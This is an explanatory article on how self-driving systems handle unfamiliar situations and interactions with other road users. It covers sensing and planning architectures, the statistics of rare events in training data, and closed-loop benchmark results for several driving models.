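# Self-driving vehicles in unfamiliar situations and in interaction with other road users

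## How a self-driving system works and where unfamiliar situations enter

A self-driving system is the hardware and software that does all the driving of a vehicle within set conditions, with no human at the wheel ready to take over. Its best-known use is the robotaxi, a driverless car that passengers hail through an app. The largest American operator is Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that its vehicles have driven more than 200 million miles autonomously.

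Most of those miles were uneventful. The remaining problems arise mainly in situations that the system's training and testing didn't cover, and in ordinary situations whose outcome depends on how another road user responds. The way the system works helps explain why both can cause problems for a car that handles normal traffic well.

### One moment of driving

A robotaxi on a two-way residential street might find a delivery van stopped in its lane. It can only pass by using the oncoming lane, and a car is approaching from the far end of the street.

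A self-driving system starts by sensing its surroundings. On Waymo's cars, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) captures the three-dimensional shape of the scene. Cameras add details such as the wording of a sign or the colour of a traffic light, and radar measures speed and keeps working in rain, fog and dust. Tesla's robotaxis use cameras alone. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) traces that choice to the company's claim that cameras, given enough driving data, can match costlier sets of sensors. Satellite positioning and motion sensors help locate the car on a map. Waymo treats its detailed maps as another input, a kind of memory that lets the onboard computer focus on what has changed, such as a temporary stop sign.

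Perception uses this stream to identify a stationary van, a car approaching at 25 mph, and a strip of free road between them. Prediction estimates how the scene will change over the next few seconds. The van will probably stay where it is, while the car may hold its speed or slow to let the robotaxi through. Planning then selects a path and a speed for the robotaxi, which can wait behind the van or pull out and pass. Control converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) places control between decision-making and the car's physical motion. The whole cycle repeats many times a second.

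The plan is usually a trajectory, a series of positions with times attached. A network can also output steering and throttle commands directly, but Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a trajectory is much easier to inspect. Engineers can test it for collisions, road boundaries and comfort before the vehicle follows it. Waymo runs such tests on board, using a separate layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law and blocks the ones that fail.

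### Separate modules or one trained network

For about two decades, engineers mostly built each stage as a separate program that passed its output to the next in a fixed format. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that this modular design makes faults easier to find and lets a team replace one part without changing the others. Its weaknesses are in the connections between stages. Guan and colleagues note that detectors are trained to improve detection scores that are only loosely related to good planning, and that the planner works from a summary that omits some of what the sensors recorded.

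Developers train an end-to-end system as a whole, from sensor input to driving output, so an error in the final path leads to corrections in every layer, including those that process the raw images. Tesla switched to this design in 2024, when version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a neural network trained on data from its fleet. Such networks generally learn first by imitating human drivers and then through reinforcement learning, in which the network tries out manoeuvres, largely in simulation, and a reward formula scores the results.

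People still write a good deal of an end-to-end system. They select the recordings and the reward formula, and they often add a conventional controller and a safety check after the network. A typical division of labour looks like this:

| Stage | Separate modules | One trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Learned from images that people have labelled; engineers fix the list of object types | Learned; object labels may serve as an extra training signal |
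| Prediction | Often learned from recorded traffic; engineers fix the format of the forecast | Learned, sometimes with no forecast that anyone can read |
| Planning | Largely hand-written rules and costs | Learned from human driving, then from a hand-written reward |
| Control | Hand-designed | Learned, or a hand-designed controller that follows the network's path |

Many real systems mix features from both columns. Networks called "end-to-end" often still produce lists of objects, lane maps or grids of occupied space, and Guan and colleagues would keep the name for them as long as the final driving task shapes the training of every part. Waymo's design also falls between the two columns. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), its components exchange learned numerical codes and are trained jointly, but they also output explicit objects and road features,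 which the validation layer needs. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* likewise describes the design as a hybrid, in which a fast module that fuses the sensor data works beside a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text.

A drawback of joint training is that failures become harder to trace to a cause. Guan and colleagues also warn that a network may come to depend on convenient signals, such as the car's current speed, and make too little use of what the cameras show.

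### Levels, limits and tests

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a human watches the road and remains responsible. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions, but the human must take over on request. At Level 4, nobody needs to stand by, because if the system cannot finish the trip, it can bring the car to a stable stop, called a minimal risk condition, on its own. Level 5 would extend this to all roads and conditions that a human driver could manage. Robotaxis without a supervisor are Level 4. The levels depend on who is responsible much more than on how well the system drives, so Tesla's consumer product stays at Level 2 even on a trip where it does all the driving.

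Driverless taxis already operate in more than a dozen American cities, so *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) goes too far in describing Level 4 as still out of reach because systems lack social reasoning. But those taxis work only within an operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which their makers designed the system. When Waymo opened in Austin in March 2025, it started inside a boundary drawn on the map, then widened it as data confirmed that the cars coped with local traffic.

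A well-chosen domain excludes many unfamiliar situations, such as driving in snow. It cannot exclude all of them, because it limits the conditions in which the vehicle drives but cannot control what happens under those conditions. For example, a dry street with a 25 mph limit may be well within the domain and still have a burning car on it.

Operators keep people on call for unfamiliar situations. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the vehicle advice or confirmation, for example that a lane is closed, and the vehicle continues to drive itself. In remote driving, the person controls the steering and brakes over a data link. In Tesla's 2025 pilot in Austin, remote staff could watch the cars and potentially intervene, in addition to the safety monitor who sat in the passenger seat.

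Two kinds of test need to be distinguished, because people often quote results from one as if they came from the other. An open-loop test feeds the system a recording of a human driving and measures how far the system's planned path departs from the human's. If the human driver in the van scene waited, a plan to pass the van scores badly, even if passing was safe. The test also doesn't expose a small error that would have grown, because the system never carries out its plan and the oncoming car moves just as it did in the recording. Waymo likens this to stepping into a video replay.

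In a closed-loop test, the simulated robotaxi moves, the oncoming car may respond, and the robotaxi makes its next decision from the resulting situation. Guan and colleagues report that a benchmark built on recorded drives and one built on reactive simulation do not always rank systems in the same order. They treat a good score on recordings as indirect evidence. Simulation is also limited because its traffic may not behave like real traffic.

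### What makes a situation unfamiliar

Engineers use the term "long tail" for the many kinds of driving event that are each rare but together common enough to matter. These events are unfamiliar for different reasons, and the reason largely determines which stage of the system goes wrong.

A new object, such as a mattress lying in the lane, first causes problems in perception. The lidar registers its shape and the cameras its colour, but a detector with a fixed list of object types has no entry for it, and may discard it or assign it to the nearest type on the list. Later stages then use the wrong label, so a mattress labelled as a pedestrian gets a forecast in which it might walk. Guan and colleagues warn of this weakness in planners that receive the scene as a list of objects, which can miss small or unusually shaped obstacles. A grid that marks space as occupied, whatever occupies it,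 gives some protection.

Waymo uses the example of a vehicle on fire ahead while the lanes themselves remain clear. A stopped car, smoke and an open lane are each familiar, but the combination is new, and perception may get each element right while the system as a whole still goes wrong. If perception describes the scene to the planner only as boxes, speeds and free space, that description leaves out the fire, and the planner treats the path past the burning car as safe. Prediction also becomes less reliable, since people near a burning car don't move like people on a pavement. The unfamiliar situation therefore affects prediction, planning and the transfer of information from perception to both.

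In another of Waymo's examples, a police officer directs traffic by hand after a collision. The detector correctly finds a person standing in the road, but this person's gestures take precedence over the traffic light and may require the car to do something otherwise forbidden, such as cross a solid line. The required behaviour is new. Perception has to read the gestures, but the main difficulty is in planning, where the rules or the training examples all favour the opposite behaviour.

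These distinctions are harder to observe in a single trained network. When the input is out-of-distribution, meaning that it differs in kind from the training data, the only visible symptom may be an odd path in the network's output. Nebot and Berrio Perez argue that a network trained on enough driving data responds sensibly to construction zones and strange pedestrian behaviour without being programmed to do so. They also concede that a network trained only by imitation handles rare cases poorly, because the recordings contain few or no examples of them.

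### Why interaction is a separate difficulty

The situation with the delivery van is familiar. City drivers meet it every day, and any large collection of driving data will contain many examples. It is still hard because the robotaxi and the oncoming car need the same stretch of road, and it is not yet settled which will go first.

*Resolving space-sharing conflicts in road user interactions through uncertainty reduction* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes such encounters using terms that Gustav Markkula, who studies road-user behaviour at the University of Leeds, and his colleagues defined in 2020. A space-sharing conflict is a situation in which two or more road users evidently intend to occupy the same space at the same time in the near future. An onlooker must be able to infer the intention from what is observable, but a collision need not be imminent. An interaction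 is a situation in which a space-sharing conflict influences the behaviour of at least two road users. If the robotaxi stops well short of the van and the other car drives through as it would have anyway, there is a conflict but no interaction. If the robotaxi instead edges out, the other driver slows down, and the robotaxi then goes, there is an interaction.

Most of this negotiation happens through movement. Slowing early is in effect an offer to yield, even if the driver doesn't intend it. Researchers call this implicit communication, and the studies that Schumann and colleagues cite found it much more common than explicit signals such as a wave or a flash of the headlights. Yu and colleagues give the example of merging into dense traffic, where the system must infer from a neighbouring vehicle's changes of speed whether that vehicle will make room.

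More pictures of mattresses would help the system recognize the mattress, but more recordings of oncoming cars would help less with predicting what another driver will do. There is no single correct forecast to learn, because the other driver's actions depend on what the robotaxi is about to do. A system that forecasts first and plans afterwards settles on a forecast before it can account for the effect of its own plan. Avoiding this took Schumann and colleagues substantially more computing in their simulation of two drivers at a junction. As long as the rules for each driver did not refer to the other, the program could use one set of forecasts for all candidate plans. Once they added priority rules, it had to produce new forecasts for every plan.

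A situation can be unfamiliar without involving other road users, like the mattress on an empty road, or involve them without being unfamiliar, like the van. It is both when another person does something unexpected. Rules and habits normally spare road users most of the negotiating; at a stop sign, for example, drivers already know who should yield. In simulations by Schumann and colleagues, such expectations made it more likely that both cars got through the junction smoothly. But when one car broke the rule, the other's reliance on it could cause a collision. The simulations used two copies of the same model driver at a simplified junction, so the result identifies a mechanism but doesn't measure how often it operates on real roads.

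Waymo (2026), for example, demonstrated its newest simulator with a car driving the wrong way. Any detector will find an ordinary car, but this one's behaviour is far outside normal traffic. The robotaxi and the other driver have a few seconds to work out who moves where, and they can't rely on the usual rule because the other driver is already breaking it.

### Where driverless services operate in December 2026

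Waymo's service grew quickly in the autumn. It began to open in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September, which brought it to 14 cities by Compton's count (2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Las Vegas followed within two weeks, when London had still not issued a permit (Popa, 2026, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*). In late October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five existing areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

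The latest counts of where Waymo operates date from 17 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) gives 15 US cities, and *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gives 13 operating areas, presumably because some areas include more than one city. As both titles indicate, the driverless cars were by then driving only on ordinary streets.

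Tesla's service is newer. In August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the Austin cars appeared to be running without supervisors on board. By November, Tesla was operating without supervisors in Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, San Antonio, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, but its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still carried one. Its cars had driven a little over 3.3 million unsupervised miles by October, a small fraction of Waymo's total. Amazon's Zoox serves Las Vegas.

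The main Chinese operators are Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide. In China, Wuhan and Chongqing allowed fully driverless commercial pilots as early as August 2022, and Pony.ai has obtained permits for ride-hailing with nobody at the wheel. WeRide has expanded furthest abroad. It has put various kinds of vehicles into more than 60 cities in 13 countries, and holds permits for driverless operation in nine.

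## Why rare situations are hard to learn from driving data

One plan for handling unfamiliar situations is to keep driving a fleet and retraining on its recordings until few situations are unfamiliar. How well this works depends on how many kinds of rare event there are and how much a network learns from each example.

### How much of the tail is still unseen

A Zipf distribution is a simple model of the long tail of driving events. It ranks the kinds of event from most to least common and gives the i-th kind a probability proportional to i^(−β), where β is above 1. A smaller β means a heavier tail. With β = 2, only 0.06% of events fall outside the thousand most common kinds. With β = 1.25, about 15% do, even though each of these rarer kinds makes up less than one event in 25,000.

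In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, compares learning about rare situations from driving data to working out a lottery's payoffs from a million tickets. The sample will almost certainly contain no jackpot, though the jackpot matters more than any other result. Severe crashes are also rare per mile, so a large set of ordinary driving data can miss the events that lead to them.

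The Good-Turing estimate gives a rough figure for the chance that the next event will be of a kind not yet in a collection. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of events. If a team sorts 1,000 unusual events into kinds and finds 60 kinds with a single example, the chance that the next unusual event will be of a kind the team hasn't seen is about 60/1,000, or 6%. The reasoning is that if the team compared each event with the other 999, exactly 60 would be of a kind not found among the others.

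The estimate does not require knowing how many kinds of event exist, but it assumes that the next event comes from the same conditions as the earlier ones, so a figure from Phoenix is of little use for Denver in January. The estimated chance of meeting something new also falls slowly as data accumulates. If event frequencies follow a Zipf distribution with β = 1.25, halving that chance takes roughly 32 times as many events.

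### Mobileye's estimate of the cost

Meeting an event once is usually not enough to learn it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, argue that learning the tail of rare events by collecting more data would take prohibitive resources. Both write for Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving technology to carmakers. Their companion essay, *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), derives the resources needed for a simplified network.

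Training adjusts the network's weights slightly after each example. A rare event with probability p appears about pT times in T examples, and each appearance pushes the weights in the right direction, so the signal grows as pT. Common examples add noise, because a driver on an ordinary road could reasonably change lanes or stay put, and the recording nudges the weights towards whichever the driver happened to do. These nudges average out to zero, but as in a random walk, their total still drifts by an amount that grows as √T. If the input has d dimensions, about √(T/d) of this drift interferes with any one rare event. The signal exceeds this noise only when T reaches about 1/(d·p²). An event ten times as rare therefore takes a hundred times as much data to learn, although ten times as much would be enough to encounter it equally often.

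After N examples, the network has learned the list down to a certain rank, and its remaining error is the total probability of everything below that rank. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) similarly describes learning in general as a frontier advancing into a heavy tail. With Zipf probabilities, the error falls as N^(−α), where α = (β − 1)/(2β). For β = 1.25, α is 0.1, so halving the error takes 2^10, or about 1,000, times as much data.

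| β | Share of events outside the 1,000 commonest kinds | Data needed to halve the chance of a new kind | Data needed to halve the error in Mobileye's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06% | 4 times as much | 16 times as much |
| 1.5 | 2.4% | 8 times as much | 64 times as much |
| 1.25 | 15% | 32 times as much | about 1,000 times as much |

The derivation relies on strong assumptions. The network has one hidden layer and learns by plain stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each example or small batch. Ninety percent of the examples are of a single common type, whose correct label is chosen at random from two equally likely values. The network also has to learn each rare event separately, so training on a mattress in the lane doesn't help it with a sofa. Real networks transfer some knowledge between similar cases, which should make rare events easier to learn. Shalev-Shwartz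 and Shashua conjecture that deep networks would scale even worse, because noise compounds from layer to layer, but they don't prove it.

The value of β is also uncertain. A β of 1.25 gives an exponent close to those the two essays cite for language models, but neither essay measures β on driving recordings. Mobileye has a commercial interest in the conclusion too, since *Driving The Long Tail* also presents Meteor, the company's tool for finding and fixing rare failures.

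Other theories of the tail give different rates. *How Rare Events Shape the Learning Curves of Hierarchical Data* (Kang et al., 2024) assumes that data follows rules whose frequencies obey a Zipf law with exponent a, and finds that error falls with an exponent of a/(1 + a). *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) attributes the difficulty mainly to having too few examples of rare cases, and less to noisy labels. All of these theories make slow progress in the tail plausible, but the factor of 1,000 comes from one model with one choice of β.

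Mobileye's other objection, which doesn't depend on the exponent, is that training normally minimises average error. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a motorcyclist lying in the road after a fall. This happens so seldom that a system could fail every time and still have a very low average error. Training would then do almost nothing to correct the fault, even though it will recur whenever the situation does.

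### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* without assuming any particular shape for the distribution's tail. They argue that safety-critical events are hard to learn because they are rare and because driving involves so many variables.

At each training step, a batch of examples is used to estimate how the weights should change. If one example in a million is safety-critical and the others contribute nothing on average, nearly every batch lacks a critical example, and the estimates vary widely around the right value. Liu and Feng prove that their variance is then at least a million times that of an estimate that counts only the contributions of the critical examples. The proof assumes that critical and ordinary examples produce adjustments of similar size. Liu and Feng expect this to be roughly true early in training,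 when the weights are still close to random. It may become less true later, as the network learns the easy examples and they produce smaller adjustments.

Engineers have standard methods for unbalanced data, such as training the network on rare classes more often. According to Liu and Feng, those methods usually handle imbalances below a thousand to one, while imbalances in safety-critical perception can exceed a million to one. The problem also gets worse as vehicles become safer, because they have fewer dangerous encounters to learn from.

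Training only on crashes would not solve this. Liu and Feng point out in a 2022 preprint that a network also needs examples of near misses to learn which actions prevent a collision. Even a recording of a crash may consist mostly of uneventful driving, so someone has to decide where the critical part begins.

### Drift and misleading cues

A network trained to imitate human drivers can also create its own unfamiliar situations, even on an empty, familiar road. If it steers slightly too far to the right, the car ends up in a position that human drivers rarely get into. The training recordings contain few examples of what to do from there, so the network's next output is less reliable and may take the car further off course. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls the mismatch with the training data covariate shift and the growing deviation compounding errors.

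*RoG-DAgger* (2026) found signs of this in simulation with SimLingo, a camera-based driving model. SimLingo had much shorter times to collision than the drivers in its training data, and collisions accounted for about 80% of its failed routes. The paper gives compounding errors as the likely explanation.

The two standard remedies are to add recordings of a car recovering from an off-course position and to use DAgger, a method in which an expert supplies the correct action for situations that the network itself has reached. *LaWanle* (2026) uses both in its training experiments. Because expert labelling is hard to scale, *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) instead lets a trajectory predictor drift and then trains it against the path in the original recording. *LEAD* (2025) narrowed the differences between what a simulated expert driver and its imitator could observe, but still attributed much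 of the remaining gap to compounding errors and an inability to recover.

A network can also imitate its examples accurately for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose camera view includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the network learns to brake when the light is on and gives little weight to the pedestrian ahead. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network doesn't start braking. It drives better with the dashboard covered, even though it then has less information.

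They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out human driving better than one without them, but it drove worse, averaging 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4 for the other network. The results varied widely, but the difference fits the dashboard example, since past movement is a good guide to what a driver will do next in a recording. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua mention a cue that matters more in traffic, the behavior of nearby cars. Copying those cars when deciding whether to stop or go usually works, but it fails when they are responding to something else or making a mistake.

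### New combinations of ordinary things

Familiar things can combine into an unfamiliar situation, as with the burning car beside an open lane. Koopman gives a less conspicuous example of two scenes that each contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. In one, a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a permanent sign, and a car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. In the other, a construction worker holds the pole, and the car must stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The main visible difference may be whether the pole is fixed in the ground.

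Ordinary features of a road scene can combine into a very large number of possible events. Fifty features can form 19,600 groups of three. Most of those groups don't need special treatment, but a developer can't easily tell in advance which ones do.

Networks can handle some new combinations of familiar situations. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, sorted driving into 23 types and kept two out of training. One was steering around an obstacle at high speed. The training data included fast driving and slow steering around obstacles, and with 2 million examples the network planned the unseen manoeuvre at least as accurately as similar ones it had trained on. With only 50,000 examples, it did clearly worse. This is evidence against the assumption in Mobileye's model that every rare event must be learned separately.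 But the new manoeuvre combined two familiar ones, whereas Koopman's second stop sign requires the car to abandon its usual response, so success at combining manoeuvres doesn't guarantee success in cases like Koopman's.

### What more data has achieved

Several companies have measured how driving improves with scale. The largest of these studies is Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel et al., 2025), which used 447,000 hours of human driving to train 84 networks of different sizes to predict how road users would move. Prediction error fell steadily as computing, network size and data increased together. Networks adapted to drive in closed-loop simulation also failed less often as scale increased. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had.

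The improvement seemed to be nearing a limit. Baniodeh and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was real unpredictability in traffic or shortcomings of the study, such as overlapping examples and simplified perception data. They also caution that they tested too narrow a range of computing power to establish a mathematical law for the driving measures.

Nvidia's results are less encouraging. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a simple camera-based network on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. From the trend, they estimated that improving its predictions of the car's position three seconds ahead by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, and by 5% about 273,000. The network's small size was part of the problem, since a larger one matched its best result with 63% less data. In closed-loop simulation on two quiet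 highway routes, however, performance stopped improving at 256 hours of training data, and the car left the drivable area after about a kilometre. They attribute this partly to covariate shift.

Zheng and colleagues trained on up to 4 million examples from about 30,000 hours of driving and found that open-loop error fell as N^(−0.188), where N is the amount of training data. At that rate, halving the error would take about 40 times as much data, far less than Mobileye's factor of 1,000. Their closed-loop scores did not follow a power law, and gains in safety and comfort slowed after a few hundred thousand examples. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), by contrast, reports that closed-loop results mostly improved roughly as a power law.

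These studies used different networks, simulators and definitions of failure, so their disagreement about closed-loop driving is hard to resolve. Together they show that more data and larger networks can improve driving faster than in Mobileye's most pessimistic example. They are weaker evidence about rare events, because their averages mostly reflect routine driving. Lane keeping made up 92% of Nvidia's data, and a network could halve its average error on that data without learning what to do about a motorcyclist lying in the road.

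### Choosing the data and responding with caution

Developers can give rare events a larger share of the training data than they have on the road. Zheng and colleagues roughly quadrupled the examples of two types of manoeuvre that their network planned badly, while keeping the total amount of data constant. Errors on those manoeuvres fell by 33% and 23%. The 33% reduction took about 17,000 extra examples. If that manoeuvre followed the overall trend, achieving the same reduction by enlarging the whole dataset would take about eight times as much data, or more than 10 million extra examples.

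Developers can automate the selection of training data. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, divide recordings into groups, run small trials to estimate how quickly each group improves the driving score, and keep adding clips from whichever group is expected to improve it most. Their method outperformed simpler selection methods with up to 82% less added data. The groups in the main experiments were cities, so the result supports careful selection in general more than searching for rare events. Developers can also generate rare scenes artificially, though *OpenLongTail* (2026) found that a close match to the target situations mattered as well as quantity.

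Mobileye's Meteor tries to find the gaps as well as fill them. It proposes a description of a failure, such as failing to detect pedestrians whose legs are hidden, searches the company's recordings for similar scenes, and checks that the failure recurs before using them for training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua illustrate the method with examples but report no measured improvement in driving. Mining of any kind is a strong argument against the claim that learning known rare events requires vast amounts of new data. It helps less with kinds of events that don't appear in the recordings, which are the ones the Good-Turing estimate covers.

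In some rare situations, the vehicle may not need to know what it is facing. It should slow down and avoid the occupied space whether the object is a mattress, a sofa or a fallen ladder. In Mobileye's model, if a thousand equally rare events shared one response and the network could learn it from all of them together, the data needed would fall by a factor of a million, because the requirement depends on the square of the probability. Koopman describes a similar approach in people, where a driver who senses that something isn't right reduces the risk first and then works out what is happening. Liu and Feng list defensive driving and roadside sensors among the ways to reduce the number of critical encounters.

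A car responds cautiously only when something triggers that response. An object in the lane can trigger it even if the system cannot classify the object. But a car that mistakes the worker's stop sign for a permanent one detects nothing unusual, so it stops, detects a clear road, and drives into the construction zone.

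## What tests with altered road scenes show

Recordings contain few unfamiliar situations, so researchers create them by changing a scene that a driving model can already handle. If everything else stays the same, any difference in the driving comes from the change.

### Fail2Drive's paired routes

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) includes 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic. The ordinary route uses CARLA's standard situations, and the altered one adds something absent from the models' training, such as a deer crossing the road in place of a pedestrian. The test is closed-loop, meaning that the model's driving affects what happens next in the simulation.

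The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by a penalty for each collision or other infraction. The success rate is the percentage of routes completed in time and without an infraction. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. SimLingo, for example, had a driving score of 71.7 and a success rate of 55% on the altered routes, for a combined score of 62.2. It scored 80.9 on the ordinary routes.

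Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned models: TCP, UniAD, Orion, HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. All seven did worse on the altered routes. Their combined scores fell by 16.3% on average and their success rates by 22.8%. PlanT 2.0's combined score fell the most, by 25%. Perception errors can't explain that drop, because PlanT 2.0 receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator.

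The size of the drop depended heavily on the type of change. These averages cover the four models that drove reliably on ordinary routes (HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0):

| What the altered route adds | Example | Average fall in combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Something the car should ignore | Roadworks in the opposite lane | 4.4% |
| An unfamiliar reason to slow down | An animal crossing the road | 7.2% |
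| An unfamiliar obstacle to steer around | A car parked at an odd angle | 33.6% |
| A need for new behaviour | A completely blocked road | 53.6% |

The 53.6% figure reflects difficulty as well as unfamiliarity. For three of the four situations in that group, the ordinary version is the same road with no obstacle, so the altered route would be harder even for a model trained on it. The routes are still solvable. A rule-based driver with full access to the simulator's data scored 94.6 on the altered routes after the researchers extended it to cover them.

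### Detecting a blocked road and driving on

In one of the new situations, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road for 60 seconds, and the car only has to stop and wait. In one run, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle across its path but planned to continue at full speed, and hit it. TransFuser++ still had the smallest decline of the four models in this situation, at 26.7%, while PlanT 2.0 had the largest, at 69.5%.

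Another test puts a wall across the road, usually printed with a photograph of a road. All four models' combined scores fell from about 100 to zero. SimLingo adjusted its path to follow the road in the picture. TransFuser++ also failed to react to the wall, even though its lidar registers a wall whatever is printed on it.

When the researchers removed the traffic cones from roadworks but left the large warning sign, PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to zero. TransFuser++ fell from 33 to zero when they removed the sign. Neither model reliably checked whether the lane was free, and both seem to have learned to change lanes in response to a particular object, much as the network in the earlier dashboard example learned to brake in response to a light.

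### Later results on the same routes

SimLingo is a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in camera images and text and outputs a driving path, often with a written explanation. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added a small network that decides, frame by frame, whether SimLingo should generate text before choosing its path. This raised its combined score on the altered routes from 62.2 to 65.6. The score on ordinary routes rose by a similar amount, so SimLingo drove better overall but still lost nearly the same share of its score on altered routes (22.7%, compared with 23.1% before).

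Newer models with lidar and a system that checks a model's plans while it drives have both done better. *AutoAgent0* (2026) tests each planned path against a separate assessment of the scene. If no path passes, a vision-language model selects a recovery manoeuvre, such as reversing or going around the obstacle, and revises that manoeuvre until it passes the same test.

| System | Ordinary routes | Altered routes |
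|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 80.9 | 62.2 |
| SimLingo with BLUE | 84.8 | 65.6 |
| TransFuser++ | 80.8 | 67.5 |
| TFv6 | 91.7 | 74.8 |
| BridgeDrive | 93.3 | 78.3 |
| BridgeDrive with run-time checks | 93.5 | 85.5 |

Almost all of BridgeDrive's improvement from the checks came on the altered routes. Part of that gain may come from extra pedestrian and static-obstacle detectors that the developers trained for this test. Recovery decisions take seconds, which may be acceptable for a stopped car but is too slow for an emergency.

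Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the highest results in *ROSE-Drive*. Their system adds separately programmed skills, such as passing an obstacle, to an unchanged driving model. With BridgeDrive as the driving model, it succeeded on 96.5% of runs, averaged over ordinary and altered routes. But they revised the final version using runs on Fail2Drive, a benchmark whose rules reserve it for held-out testing. An earlier version, frozen before those revisions, is better evidence about unfamiliar situations. It raised SimLingo's average success rate from 67.2% to 80%.

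### When stopping scores worse than a collision

A self-driving system can also get a high driving score despite making a bad decision. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) narrowed the gap between two parked cars in CARLA step by step until it closed. At the four narrowest widths, the right decision was to stop. BridgeDrive and SimLingo never stopped in 12 runs each, and BridgeDrive pushed one parked car as far as 55 metres.

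In one matched pair of runs with the gap fully closed, TFv6 stopped and scored 39.1, while BridgeDrive forced its way past and scored 54.5. The driving score penalised the collision but gave BridgeDrive more credit for finishing the route. At the blocked widths, SimLingo had the highest average, 52.2, while the models that always stopped averaged 37.8 to 40.6. Forcing a way through didn't always lead to a higher score, since BridgeDrive averaged only 36.1. Fail2Drive partly avoids this problem by removing the blockage after a minute, so a car that waits can still finish, and by counting success separately.

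Bulat and colleagues also had the models turn left across a stream of oncoming cars. In 29 runs per model, the gaps were too short and the car should have waited. TFv6 waited in six, BridgeDrive in three, and the other learned models in none. So a model that stops for a blocked road may still fail to wait for moving traffic.

### Pedestrians and stopped cars in real scenes

In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) tested models on real camera images. They took 4,273 scenes from two public datasets and inserted a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into the vehicle's path, changing only the pixels of the object and its shadow. They placed the object where the front bumper would be 0.5 to 2 seconds later if the vehicle kept driving as recorded.

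Each model planned a path for the original scene and another for the edited one. The researchers then checked both plans against the inserted object. The first plan shows what would happen if the model ignored the object, so the difference between the two measures its reaction. The table gives the increase in the share of safe plans, in percentage points, for objects two seconds ahead:

| Model | Scenes | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
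|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | NAVSIM | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| ReCogDrive | NAVSIM | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| DriveWAM | NAVSIM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| SimWAM | NAVSIM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Nvidia | 35.1 | 35.7 | 25.7 |
| Alpamayo 2 | Nvidia | 34.1 | 15.9 | 25.2 |

DriveWAM and SimWAM build on video-generation networks, and the other four are vision-language-action models. Each row uses scenes from a dataset that the model was trained on. The two Alpamayo models, both from Nvidia, reacted most, but even in the best case, 62% of plans were unsafe. Some models barely reacted. When a crossing pedestrian appeared, 35% of AutoVLA's plans moved by less than 5 centimetres on average.

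Most of these collisions were avoidable. The vehicles were travelling at no more than 40 km/h. At that speed, a vehicle can stop within the distance it would otherwise cover in two seconds by braking at about 2.8 m/s², and emergency braking on a dry road can reach about 8 m/s². Excluding the cases where even emergency braking would have failed barely changed the results.

The Alpamayo models also write out their reasoning before planning. When a pedestrian was in the way, they usually mentioned the pedestrian and wrote that the car should slow or stop, but the motion they planned didn't slow the car enough. Like TransFuser++ at the blocked road, the models had the relevant information but didn't act on it.

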